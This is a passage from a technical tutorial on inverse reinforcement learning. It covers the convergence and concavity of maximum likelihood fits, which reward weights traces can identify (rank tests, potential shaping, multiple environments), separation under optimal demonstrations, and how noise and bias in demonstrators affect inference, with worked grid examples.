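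The second step improves the policy but doesn't make it optimal for the current weights, so the expected features are computed from a slightly wrong policy. The error stays small if the weights change slowly. In the analysis by Zeng and colleagues, the error in the action values after each round is at most γ times the previous error plus an amount proportional to the latest change in the weights. With γ = 0.9 and weight changes of constant size, the error in the long run is at most ten times that added amount.

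Small steps keep the policy accurate but slow the weights down. For a run of K rounds, Zeng and colleagues set α proportional to 1/K^σ and get the best balance at σ = 1/2. The average policy error and the average squared gradient then both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, so halving either takes about four times as many rounds. A small gradient only shows that the weights are near a point where the likelihood is level. For a linear reward, Zeng and colleagues argue that every such point is a global maximum. (What the guarantee is worth for non-linear rewards comes later.)

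### When a local maximum is global

The argument depends on concavity. A function is concave if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never falls below the straight line joining them. Every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum, though more than one point may attain it.

Zeng and colleagues infer concavity from their duality theorem, but there is also a direct reason. The soft value of the starting state is the largest value that any policy π can achieve of

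θ·μ(π) + entropy(π)/β

For any one policy, this is a straight-line function of θ, so its maximum over policies is convex, meaning it curves upwards like a bowl. The log-likelihood is β times the value of θ·μ_E minus this maximum, where μ_E is the demonstrator's expected features. It is concave because subtracting a convex function from a linear one gives a concave function.

This argument uses the demonstrator's true expected features and a likelihood averaged over every trace the demonstrator might produce. A real observer has a finite number of traces. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difference matters when transitions are random. They compare maximum likelihood with min-max IRL, which chooses θ to minimise

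max over π of [θ·μ(π) + entropy(π)/β] − θ·μ̂

where μ̂ is the average of the recorded features. It picks the reward under which the recorded features fall least short of the best achievable value. The expression is a convex function minus a straight-line one, so min-max IRL is a convex problem whatever the data.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour work with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. For one trace from a fixed start, with β = 1, their result is

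−log-likelihood = [V(start) − reward along the trace] + Σ [V(s′) − average V after (s,a)]

The first bracket is the min-max loss, and the sum is the residual. Each term of the residual compares the state in which the demonstrator landed with the average of the states in which it could have landed. If transitions are deterministic, these terms are zero, so the two methods give the same answer and both problems are convex. When transitions are random, the residual averages to zero over unlimited data but not over a finite set of traces. It is also the difference of two convex functions of θ, so it need not be convex.

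Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-step example to prove that this can spoil the likelihood. The demonstrator first chooses between a sure action, which leads to room Y, and a gamble, which leads to room X or room Y with equal probability. In either room it can press a button, which is worth x in room X and y in room Y, or do nothing, which is worth 0. The observer sees one trace, in which the demonstrator gambles, lands in Y and presses the button.

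| x | y | Probability of the recorded choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.275 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.193 |
| −4 | 2 | 0.228 |

The middle row is exactly halfway between the other two, but the likelihood is lower there than at either end, which is impossible for a concave function. The example has no spurious local maximum, since raising x always raises the likelihood. It therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that gradient ascent often gets stuck. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether maximum likelihood IRL is computationally tractable under random transitions.

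The two methods also push x in opposite directions on this trace. Maximum likelihood favours an ever higher x, because a demonstrator who gambles when it could go straight to Y presumably wants a chance of reaching X. Min-max IRL favours an ever lower x, because the trace contains no button press in room X. It treats landing in Y as something the demonstrator achieved, although it happened by chance. With many traces, about half the gambles land in X and the difference between the methods shrinks. A convex objective may therefore need more data, as the section on numbers of traces discusses.

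Deterministic moves alone do not guarantee concavity, because the proof also assumes that each trace runs to the final step. If a trace stops early, the cancellation leaves the value of the last state with a plus sign, and the log-likelihood may not be concave. Weighting all choices equally when γ is below 1 also leaves extra terms, but these preserve concavity. The fitted model then no longer matches the discounted features exactly.

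None of this applies to MLIRL, because its averaged backup is not a maximum over policies. Suppose a walker can go home, which is worth 0, or enter a room where it will choose between an action worth θ and one worth 0. The only recorded choice is entering the room. Let β and γ be 1.

| θ | Value of the room in MLIRL | Probability of entering |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.03 | 0.492 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.441 |
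| −1.28 | −0.28 | 0.431 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.853 |

Gradient ascent from θ = −2 lowers θ forever. As θ falls, the walker hardly ever picks the bad action, so the room becomes nearly harmless and the likelihood rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds it. A positive θ would explain the walker's choice far better, and gradient ascent from θ = 0 does raise θ. In the soft model, the value of the room is log(1 + exp(θ)), which increases with θ everywhere, so gradient ascent raises θ from every starting point.

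### Estimating the policy first

Another family of methods, which dates back to work by the econometricians Hotz and Miller in 1993, avoids replanning for each set of weights. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains, Hotz and Miller showed that the observed log-odds of choices identify differences in value when the payoffs include random shocks of the kind Rust assumed. If a demonstrator picks one action 80% of the time and the other 20%, the two actions' soft values differ by ln 4 when β = 1. The observer can calculate this difference from the frequencies without knowing the reward.

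For a linear reward, this leads to a simple procedure. The observer first estimates the policy from the recorded choices. Under that fixed policy, the observer calculates the expected features to go F(s,a) and the entropy bonus E(s,a) that the demonstrator can expect from later choices. The action values are then approximately

Q(s,a) = θ·F(s,a) + E(s,a)

where F and E are known numbers. Putting these values into the Boltzmann rule turns the fit into a logistic regression, whose log-likelihood is concave even when transitions are random. The catch is that errors in the estimated policy carry over to F and E, and they can be large for states that the demonstrator rarely visited.

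*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces a more general version called GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward. It does not require a linear reward. With β = 1, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and let u(s,a) be the logarithm of the predicted probability.
2. Fix the average reward in each state by requiring Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), where the observer chooses the averaging weights μ and the level g. The simplest choice is to declare that one "anchor" action has a known reward, such as zero.
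3. Solve Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′).
4. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a′|s) Q(s,a′) + g(s).

The procedure works because u is already a reward that explains the behaviour. Its exponentials sum to 1 in every state, so every state has a soft value of log 1 = 0. The value of future states therefore doesn't affect the choice of action, and the demonstrator chooses each action with exactly the predicted probability. The other steps replace u with the reward that implies the same behaviour and satisfies the condition in step 2. The equation in step 3 is linear in Q, so the observer can solve it by regression on recorded transitions.

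We can test this on the earlier demonstrator who stays half the time, with γ = 0.98. Leaving is the anchor, with a reward of 0. Both values of u are ln 0.5 = −0.693. Leaving ends the trace, so Q(leave) = −0.693, while Q(stay) = −0.693 + 0.98 × (−0.693) = −1.372. The reward for staying is Q(stay) − Q(leave) = −0.68, the same value we got by fitting the soft model.

The choice of anchor is a real assumption. If leaving actually cost 1, the same behaviour would imply a reward of −0.70 for staying, and staying would pay better than leaving instead of worse. GenPQR also takes logarithms of small probabilities, which are hard to estimate. Predicting 0.1% for an action when the truth is 1% changes u by 2.3. An earlier method, DeepPQR, requires a single anchor action that the demonstrator takes often. GenPQR allows the anchor to differ between states, or fixes an average reward instead, and it recovered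 rewards more accurately than DeepPQR in the paper's experiments. (Its error bounds belong with the guarantees for general rewards.)

### Step size, stopping, starting points and β

Gradient ascent can converge slowly even when the likelihood is concave. At zero weights, the likelihood of the twenty walks curves about 320 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The sharp direction limits the step size α, because gradient ascent can't converge to the maximum if α is above about 0.026. Steps this small make slow progress in the flat direction, so with α = 0.02, gradient ascent needs roughly 1,500 steps to bring the puddle weight within 0.01 of its fitted value.

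Rescaling the features helps. Counting ground in units of four cells reduces the ratio from about 320 to about 66. Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature, reaches weights of −0.80 and −3.60 after one step from zero and is correct to two decimal places after three steps. However, it needs second derivatives, and where the likelihood isn't concave it can move toward a minimum or saddle point instead of a maximum.

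The single-loop algorithm needs one step size for the policy and another for the reward. In their robot simulations, which used neural networks for the reward, Zeng and colleagues used 0.003 for the policy networks and 0.0001 for the reward network. They trained the policy for ten episodes before each reward update and averaged over five traces each from the expert and the current policy to reduce noise in the gradient.

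Vroman varied the number of iterations and kept the number that gave the best results. If "best" refers to reward collected under the true reward function, an observer who is trying to find that function can't do the same. The observer can instead choose the number that gives the highest likelihood on traces held back from the fit. In the soft model, the observer can also stop when the expected features are close enough to the observed ones, but a close match does not guarantee accurate weights. In the twenty walks, a mismatch of 0.1 puddle cells would leave the puddle weight off by about 0.5.

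Stopping rules can also distort comparisons between methods. When Vroman compared seven methods on a 16-by-16 grid, maximum causal entropy IRL ran for 100 iterations and the others for 1,000. The causal entropy method ended with its highest weight on the wrong feature, possibly because its optimisation had not finished.

One starting point is enough for the soft model if moves never fail and the traces are complete. Otherwise it is safer to run the fit from several starting points and keep the weights with the highest likelihood. Zero is a sensible starting point to include, since it avoids the trap in the room example. For the soft model with random transitions, the min-max solution is another good starting point, because it comes from a convex problem and approaches the maximum likelihood solution as data accumulate.

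The choice of β does not change the fitted probabilities at the maximum, but it does affect the search for that maximum. The gradient with respect to θ is proportional to β, and each change in θ is multiplied by β again before it reaches the choice probabilities. Doubling β therefore quadruples the effect of each step, so a step size that worked at β = 1 may overshoot at β = 2 unless the observer divides it by four.

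## Which weights the traces can determine

Maximizing the likelihood determines the weights only if a single set of weights reaches the maximum. On Vroman's five-by-five grid, a whole line of weights reaches it, because adding the same number to all three weights does not change the agent's choices. A combination of weights is identified if unlimited traces would determine its value. For a linear reward under the soft model, an observer who knows the environment can work out, before recording any traces, which combinations are identified.

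### Curvature and the rank test

With unlimited traces, maximum likelihood and min-max IRL pick the same weights, so we can study the simpler min-max loss:

V(start) − θ·μ_E

If this loss curves upwards in every direction, it has at most one minimum. If it is flat in some direction, the observer can move the weights that way without making the fit worse. The term θ·μ_E is linear in θ, so all the curvature comes from V(start).

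We already have the gradient of V(s), which is Σ π(a|s) F(s,a), the average of the expected features to go. When we differentiate again, both π and F change. The change in π(a|s) is βπ(a|s) times the gap between F(s,a) and its average, which produces a covariance. F(s,a) changes only through the values of the next states. Together these give

∇²V(s) = β Cov(s) + γ Σ π(a|s) T(s′|s,a) ∇²V(s′)

where Cov(s) is the covariance matrix of F(s,a) across the actions in state s, with each action weighted by its probability. Applying the same equation to s′ and to every later state gives

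curvature = β × expected sum of γ^t Cov(s_t)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive this formula for a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Their factor is 1/β rather than β because their β is the weight of the entropy bonus, the inverse of the β used here.

Let d be a direction, a list of changes with one for each weight. The curvature along d is β times the expected discounted sum of the variance of d·F(s,a) across actions. Variances are never negative, so they cannot cancel, and the soft model gives every action positive probability. The curvature is therefore zero exactly when d·F(s,a) is the same for all actions in every state the demonstrator can reach.

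If the log-likelihood has zero curvature along a direction d at one θ, it is flat all the way along d, unlike x⁴, which has zero curvature at zero but isn't flat nearby. Here d·F(s,a) is the total that the demonstrator can expect from an extra reward d·φ after taking action a in state s. If no action in any reachable state affects this total, no policy does either, so adding any multiple of d·φ to the reward changes no choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour likewise prove that θ and θ + d produce the same distribution of traces exactly when d is in the kernel of the curvature matrix (the matrix times d is zero), and that the kernel is the same for every θ.

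Since the answer doesn't depend on θ, the observer can calculate it at θ = 0, where the demonstrator chooses at random:

1. Compute F(s,a) for every action in every reachable state.
2. In each state, subtract the F of one action from the F of each of the others.
3. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix and find its rank, the number of rows that are linearly independent.

The rank is the number of independent combinations of weights that the traces can determine. The number of weights minus the rank is the number of independent directions in weight space that the traces leave undetermined.

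### What the two starts determine

In the example of the twenty walks, the differences in ground, puddle and goal between going round and going through give a matrix with one row for each start:

(3, −1, 0)

(5, −1, 0)

The rows are independent, so the rank is 2 and one direction, (0, 0, 1), is undetermined. This direction corresponds to the weight of the goal. Every walk ends at the goal, so the walks contain no information about how much the walker values reaching it.

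With start A alone, the rank would be 1. Even if we set the goal aside, the traces would determine only 3g − p, and every pair of weights with 3g − p = 1.386 would fit the ten walks from A equally well. One such pair is g = 0 and p = −1.39, which describes a walker who doesn't mind ground at all. Another is g = −0.90 and p = −4.07, the pair we found from both starts. The two pairs give the same predictions from A, but from B the first predicts that 80% of walkers will go round and the second predicts that 40% will.

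The new start helps because the walker could not reach B from A. On the six-cell grid, by contrast, a demonstrator who starts in the top left can reach every other cell, so starting some traces elsewhere may speed up learning but cannot raise the rank.

Full rank does not guarantee accurate weights either. Suppose we raise the fitted ground weight by 0.25 and the puddle weight by 1. The predicted share of walkers going round falls from 80% to 76% at A and rises from 40% to 46% at B. The log-likelihood of the twenty walks drops by only about 0.13, so they barely distinguish the two sets of weights. At the fitted weights the likelihood curves about 400 times more sharply in its sharpest direction than in its flattest. (The section on numbers of traces turns such curvatures into standard errors.)

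### Potential shaping

All undetermined directions have a common form. Pick any number ψ(s) for each state, and change the reward from r(s,a) to

r(s,a) + ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) ψ(s′)

This change is called potential shaping, and ψ is the potential. It adds the potential of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted expected potential of the next state. Along a trace, these terms cancel on average, except for the potential of the first state, which no action can affect. Every action value in state s therefore rises by ψ(s), so the Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities as before.

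Conversely, if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities in every state, their action values can differ only by an amount ψ(s) that is the same for all actions. The state values then also differ by ψ(s), and subtracting one Bellman equation from the other shows that the rewards differ by ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) ψ(s′).

This argument extends beyond the soft model to any backup whose result rises by c when all action values rise by c, provided the Bellman equation has a unique solution. The ordinary maximum and mellowmax both qualify. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2023) proved the result for Boltzmann choice on optimal action values. The Boltzmann average also qualifies wherever its equations have only one solution. Running a fixed number of backups, as Vroman did, can break the cancellation at the planning horizon. The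 fit may then seem to determine a weight that planning further ahead would leave undetermined.

For a reward that can take any value for each state and action, the ambiguity is large. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer who knows the demonstrator's soft-optimal policy exactly can still choose any state values v whatsoever. Each choice leads to exactly one reward that explains the policy:

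r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

We can confirm the size of the ambiguity on the six-cell grid, which has 13 combinations of a cell and a move, including the stay at the goal. The probabilities in each cell must sum to 1, so only 7 of the policy's 13 probabilities are independent. A reward with one value for each combination therefore has 6 degrees of freedom that the policy doesn't determine, one for each cell.

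### When a restricted set of features rules out shaping

A linear reward is a weighted sum of its features, so shaping can keep the traces from determining the weights only if some weighted sum of the features equals ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) ψ(s′) for some potential ψ.

Rewards that depend only on the state rule out most potentials, because the expected potential of the next state must then be the same for every action. Some still get through. Here is a reward on the six-cell grid, with γ = 0.9, that has no effect on behaviour:

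| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top row** | −0.9 | 1 | 0 (goal) |
| **Bottom row** | 1 | −0.9 | 1 |

An agent that starts in the top left collects −0.9 and then 0.9 × 1, which cancel. Each later pair of moves cancels in the same way until the agent reaches the goal, so every route is worth zero. The pattern works because every move until then goes from one colour of an imaginary chessboard to the other.

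Cao and colleagues give the general condition in terms of linked states. Two states are linked if the agent can move to either from the same state. When moves never fail, traces determine a state-only reward up to an added constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. On our grid, these chains connect only cells of the same colour. If the agent could also stand still, the start would be linked to its neighbours and the chessboard reward would change behaviour. With random transitions, Cao and colleagues also require each state to have as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as it has possible next states. They note that Fu and colleagues gave a similar result in 2018 but did not state precisely what it required of the actions.

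The three features of our grid rule out the chessboard reward even without standing still. The bottom left and bottom middle cells are both ground, so a linear reward must treat them alike, whereas the chessboard reward gives them 1 and −0.9. The only shaping that "is ground", "is a puddle" and "is the goal" can express is a constant. The rank is therefore 2, and the traces determine how much better or worse the puddle and the goal are than ground. A puddle weight of −2 and one of −12 are then distinguishable in principle, because a noisy demonstrator wades through the puddle at different rates under each. (A perfectly optimal demonstrator would never wade in either case, which the next section takes up.)

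But this certainty comes from assuming that the three features describe the reward. If the demonstrator values individual ground cells differently, the three-feature fit still returns a single answer, but that answer is wrong. The traces can sometimes reveal this mistake. Cao and colleagues show that a policy is consistent with a state-only reward only if one set of state values explains the log-odds of all actions in all states, and many policies fail this condition.

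### What a deadline reveals

A demonstrator with a fixed number of steps left behaves differently as the deadline approaches, which gives the observer more information about the reward. At the last step, only the immediate reward and a final reward matter. If the observer knows the final reward, the log-odds between actions give the differences in their immediate rewards. One step earlier, the log-odds also depend on the values of the next states, which follow from the same unknown rewards. Each additional step adds equations without adding unknowns, as long as the reward stays the same over time.

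Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), analysed this case for soft-optimal demonstrators in deterministic environments with no final reward. Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random transitions and to any known final reward. They prove that the traces determine the reward up to a constant if two conditions hold:

- There is some number of moves after which the demonstrator could be in any of the states.
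- Different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of discounted time in each state. More precisely, the lists of expected times must include as many linearly independent ones as there are states.

In a deterministic environment where the demonstrator can stand still at the start, both conditions hold once the deadline is at least one step longer than the shortest path to the farthest state. On the six-cell grid with standing still allowed, the farthest cell is three moves away, so a deadline of four steps is enough. If the demonstrator has to move at every step, no deadline is long enough, because it can be at the start only after an even number of moves and in the two cells next to it only after an odd number.

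Even if the agent cannot stand still, the conditions hold if the start lies on two loops whose lengths share no common factor. In a three-state example from Cao and colleagues, the loops take two and three moves, and seven steps are enough.

These results require the observer to see the policy at every step before the deadline, which takes many separate traces. They don't apply when the demonstrator has no deadline and only the recording stops, because the demonstrator is planning for steps after the recording ends.

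### A second environment or discount factor

Shaping depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a change to the reward that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment will often affect it in another. If two demonstrators share a reward but face different transition probabilities or discount factors, the observer can rule out rewards that explain only one demonstrator's behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates a condition of Cao and colleagues, under which some ambiguity remains if a potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same change of reward.

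Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is determined up to a constant when only trivial potentials do this. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a calculation. For each action a, write the transition probabilities as a matrix T_a, with superscripts for the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Then stack the blocks

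(I − γ₁T_a¹, I − γ₂T_a²)

for all actions. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. For linear rewards, Rolland and colleagues add the features to the matrix. They show that even the constant can be determined if no weighted sum of the features is constant.

The goal weight in our walking example shows how this works. Suppose a second walker has the same reward as the first but a discount factor of 0.9, counting from the first cell of the route. Going round now delays the goal, so it appears in the feature differences:

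(2.71, −1, −0.171) from start A

(4.10, −1, −0.310) from start B

With the ground and puddle weights found earlier, the impatient walker goes round the puddle from A 84% of the time if the goal weight is 0, but only 48% of the time if it is 10. The goal weight can therefore be inferred from how often this walker gets wet to arrive sooner.

| Recorded choices | Rank | Undetermined changes to (ground, puddle, goal) |
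|---|---|---|
| Patient walker, start A | 1 | (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 1) |
| Patient walker, both starts | 2 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Impatient walker, both starts | 2 | (0.1, 0.1, 1) |
| Both walkers, both starts | 3 | none |
| Patient walker, both starts, may stay at home for a reward of 0 | 3 | none |

The impatient walker alone doesn't determine the goal weight either. Adding 1 at the goal is worth the same as adding 0.1 at every step from then on, so the change in the third line amounts to an extra 0.1 per step forever. Combining the walkers does determine the weight, and so does letting the walker refuse the walk, as the last line shows.

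Adding demonstrations with a second discount factor does not always determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that, when the transitions are identical, it determines an unrestricted reward exactly when a single demonstrator would determine a state-only reward. On the six-cell grid, this condition fails unless the agent can stand still.

Some weights cannot be determined, no matter how many environments the observer adds. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or a stock price, which changes without being affected by the agent or the rest of the state. A walker who enjoys sunshine gets the same amount of it on every route, so the weight of "is sunny" never affects the walker's choices. The weight of "is a puddle and it is raining" can still be determined, because the walker can avoid puddles when it rains.

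These theorems assume that the two demonstrators have the same reward r(s,a). This is a strong assumption for two different people, and it can fail even for one person. If the reward depends on the next state, r(s,a) is an average over next states, so it changes with the transition probabilities. Shaping based on the actual next state, ψ(s) − γψ(s′), cancels in every environment with the same discount factor, so changing the transitions alone would never reveal it.

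Rolland and colleagues point out that when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so the observer may conclude from the test that the reward is determined when it is not. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the equations are by comparing the largest singular value with the second smallest. The smallest is always zero because of the constant.

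### Choosing an answer without new information

An observer who can't collect other kinds of traces can still get a single answer by imposing a normalisation, an extra condition that only one of the equally good rewards satisfies. GenPQR does this by fixing either the reward of an anchor action or the average reward in each state. Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* that fixing the payoff of one reference action determines the payoffs of the others, if the analyst also knows the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks.

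Such a condition adds information if it comes from known facts or data rather than a guess. If a shopkeeper really earns nothing on a day the shop is closed, setting the reward for closing to zero is correct and makes the other inferred rewards accurate too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly lists a known policy with zero expected reward in every state as a condition that identifies the reward exactly. The observer can also use separate records of the average outcome in each state under the demonstrator's own policy, if those outcomes measure the reward.

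If the observer sets the reference reward to zero only for convenience, the condition selects an answer without adding information about the true reward. The same is true of preferring the smallest weights, or of keeping whatever sum the random starting weights had, as gradient ascent did on Vroman's grid. All the candidates fit the traces equally well, so the observer can't detect a wrong choice from the likelihood, but may detect one by using a second environment. Cao and colleagues note that two policies may have no common reward, in which case the observer learns that some assumption is false.

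Choosing arbitrarily among rewards that differ only by shaping does no harm as long as the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Shaping adds ψ(s) to the value of every policy from state s, so it doesn't change the difference in value between any two policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves this and concludes that comparing policies in this setting does not require recovering the exact reward.

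Adding the chessboard reward can do a lot of harm when the environment changes. Suppose the true weights on the six-cell grid are 0, −2 and 1, and an observer who fits a separate reward for each cell happens to arrive at the true reward plus the chessboard reward, which fits the traces perfectly. If the agent then becomes able to stand still, stepping down from the start and staying there forever is worth −0.9 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 under the fitted reward, while walking to the goal is worth 6.561. An agent that plans with the fitted reward would never reach the goal, although the demonstrator would still go there.

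The observer doesn't always need to remove all the ambiguity to avoid such failures, as long as the rewards that still fit lead to the same behaviour in the new environment. For instance, an unknown weight for sunshine makes no difference where the agent can't influence how much sunshine it gets, but it matters if the agent can choose between an indoor and an outdoor route. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which traces from two environments are enough to train an optimal agent in a third.

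## Optimal traces, noisy traces and errors of the wrong kind

The twenty walks gave finite weights because the walkers from each start did not all take the same route. Suppose instead that all ten walkers from start A go round the puddle. Let x = 3g − p be the value of going round minus the value of going through. With β = 1, the likelihood of their ten choices is (1/(1 + exp(−x)))^10.

| Value gap x | Likelihood of ten walks round the puddle |
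|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1.386 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.935 |
| 10 | 0.9995 |

The likelihood rises towards 1 but never reaches it, so no finite x maximises it. Adding ten more walks of the same kind would not change this.

### Separation

In logistic regression, statisticians call this problem separation. In IRL, it arises when some weights make every recorded action strictly better than its alternatives. Multiplying those weights by ever larger numbers makes the modelled demonstrator more reliable and pushes the probability of the traces towards 1.

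The detour on the six-cell grid, for example, has probability 0.28 under the weights 0, −2 and 1, and 0.93 under weights ten times as large. If two actions tie for best, the probability of the recorded one can't exceed one half, but the weights still grow without limit. The path that Vroman fitted on the five-by-five grid was also optimal, so its likelihood of 0.1662 may depend partly on when the fit stopped.

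The direction of the weights may converge even though their size grows without limit. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on logistic regression with separable data approaches the max-margin direction. Among all weights of a given length, those in this direction make the smallest gap in the data as large as possible.

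Suppose all twenty walkers go round, from both starts. The gaps are 3g − p from A and 5g − p from B, and the max-margin direction is (3, −1). The fitted walker therefore likes ground three times as strongly as it dislikes puddles. A walker with weights of −1 for ground and −20 for a puddle would also go round almost every time from these starts, but only this second walker would wade at a start where the detour crosses 30 ground cells.

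The weights approach this direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that their size grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For the ten walks from A, starting from zero with a step size of 0.02, x is 5.3 after 100 steps, 7.6 after 1,000 and 9.9 after 10,000. In their experiments, gradient descent with momentum gave the same direction, but Adam did not.

The theorem requires strict separation, a small constant step size, and log-odds for each choice that are a fixed linear function of the weights. The walks satisfy these conditions because each involves one choice between two routes. In longer problems, the log-odds depend on the weights through planning. With Boltzmann choice on optimal action values, they are linear only while the optimal policy stays the same, so the theorem applies to a two-action problem once the fit has settled among weights that share one optimal policy.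 In the soft model, the log-odds also contain an entropy term that stays bounded as the weights grow. This suggests a similar limit, but the theorem doesn't cover this case. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to more than two options, but they give each option its own set of weights, whereas all actions in IRL share one set.

### What a stopping rule or a prior decides

When the traces are separated, something other than the traces must set the size of the weights. Stopping early is one way. Another is a penalty on the squared weights, which amounts to a normal prior centred on zero. For the ten walks from A, these choices give very different answers:

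| Rule | Fitted gap x | Predicted share who wade |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after 100 steps | 5.3 | 0.5% |
| Stop after 10,000 steps | 9.9 | 0.005% |
| Prior with standard deviation 1 | 3.4 | 3.4% |
| Prior with standard deviation 10 | 7.2 | 0.07% |

A hard limit on the size of the weights, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume in their analysis, also keeps the estimate finite. But if the data are separated, the estimate lies exactly on the limit, so the observer's choice of limit determines the estimate's length.

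The gap is still positive in every row of the table, so an agent that plans with any of these rewards goes round from A, as the walkers did. A method can therefore score well on optimal traces in the environment where it learned, even if the size of its weights is meaningless.

An observer can use traces held back from the fit to decide when to stop, but must choose what to measure on them. Soudry and colleagues prove that if the max-margin direction gets even one held-back example wrong, the log-loss on the held-back data eventually grows without limit, even while the share of correct predictions may be improving. They therefore advise using the error rate to decide when to stop, which is sensible if the observer only wants to know the best action. An observer who wants a believable reward also needs the probabilities, and the log-likelihood fairly penalizes overconfidence in them. One held-back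 walker who wades from A lowers the log-likelihood by 5.3 after 100 steps and by 9.9 after 10,000.

### Why moderate noise helps

A perfect demonstrator's choices show which action is better but not by how much. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, the frequency of errors also indicates the size of the difference, because errors are more common when the actions are close in value.

To calculate how much more, take a choice between two actions whose true values differ by 1, and suppose the observer knows β. The demonstrator picks the better action with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−β)). The information one choice carries about the gap in value is the curvature of its log-likelihood, which is β²p(1 − p).

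| β | Better action chosen | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

The information peaks near β = 2.4, where the demonstrator errs about once in twelve choices. At β = 10, it errs about once in 22,000, and each choice carries roughly a hundredth as much information. At low β, errors are common, but their frequency depends little on the gap. The best β also depends on the gap's size (it is 24 for a gap of 0.1), so no single level of noise is best for every choice in an environment.

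Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, extended this idea from noise to bias. They simulated demonstrators whose planning departs from the Bellman equation in known ways, such as looking only a few steps ahead or overestimating the chance of good outcomes. In 20 random MDPs with 64 candidate rewards each, they computed the exact posterior over rewards from short traces. Every type of irrationality except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that led to better inference than perfect rationality. With traces of 30 steps, a strongly optimistic demonstrator was the most informative.

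They also prove that in some one-state problems with two actions, an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a rational policy but can identify it exactly from a Boltzmann policy. The same action is best under every candidate reward, so the rational policy never changes, while the Boltzmann policy's choice probabilities differ for each reward. The proof assumes that the observer sees these probabilities exactly, which would take unlimited traces.

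In their driving simulation, a car merges into traffic and its driver plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. An approximate maximum likelihood method recovered weights whose cosine similarity to the true ones was 0.999, 0.940 and 0.350 respectively. The driver who planned 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards. The weights with a similarity of 0.350 still led to trajectories with a normalised return of 0.856, compared with 0.939 for the weights with a similarity of 0.999.

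### When the bias is not in the model

These gains require an observer who knows the bias. Chan and colleagues also tested an observer that treats every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and its inferences could be worse than the prior. In one of their grids, a short-sighted demonstrator walks to a nearby reward because a better one lies beyond its planning horizon. The Boltzmann observer infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

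Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do better than the Boltzmann assumption, even when the observer assumed the wrong strength. For short-sighted demonstrators, the observer could confuse a fixed planning horizon with heavy discounting and still do better than under the Boltzmann assumption. All these demonstrators were simulated and each had a single bias, which favors an observer that only has to identify the type of bias.

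Our walking example shows how a wrong discount factor distorts the weights. The impatient walker from the previous section has a discount factor of 0.9 and weights of −0.90 for ground, −4.07 for a puddle and 10 for the goal. It goes round 48% of the time from A and 6% from B. An observer who assumes no discounting fits weights of −1.31 for ground and −3.87 for a puddle. The puddle then seems 3.0 times as bad as ground instead of 4.5 times, because the observer mistakes impatience for a dislike of walking. The fit reproduces both frequencies exactly, so the observer can't detect the error from the likelihood. But the error matters for a patient agent facing a detour of four ground cells, which will wade through the puddle under the fitted weights when it should go round under the true ones.

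False beliefs about the environment cause similar errors. Suppose a narrow path shortens the route by one ground cell but carries a 30% risk of slipping into a puddle, and the demonstrator takes it, unaware of the risk. An observer who assumes the demonstrator knows the odds will conclude that a puddle is at most about 3.3 times as bad as a ground cell, however bad the demonstrator actually considers puddles.

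More traces don't correct such mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove convergence rates that hold even when the model is wrong, but the fit then converges to the weights that come closest to explaining the behaviour (the next section gives the rates).

### Which mistakes are harmless

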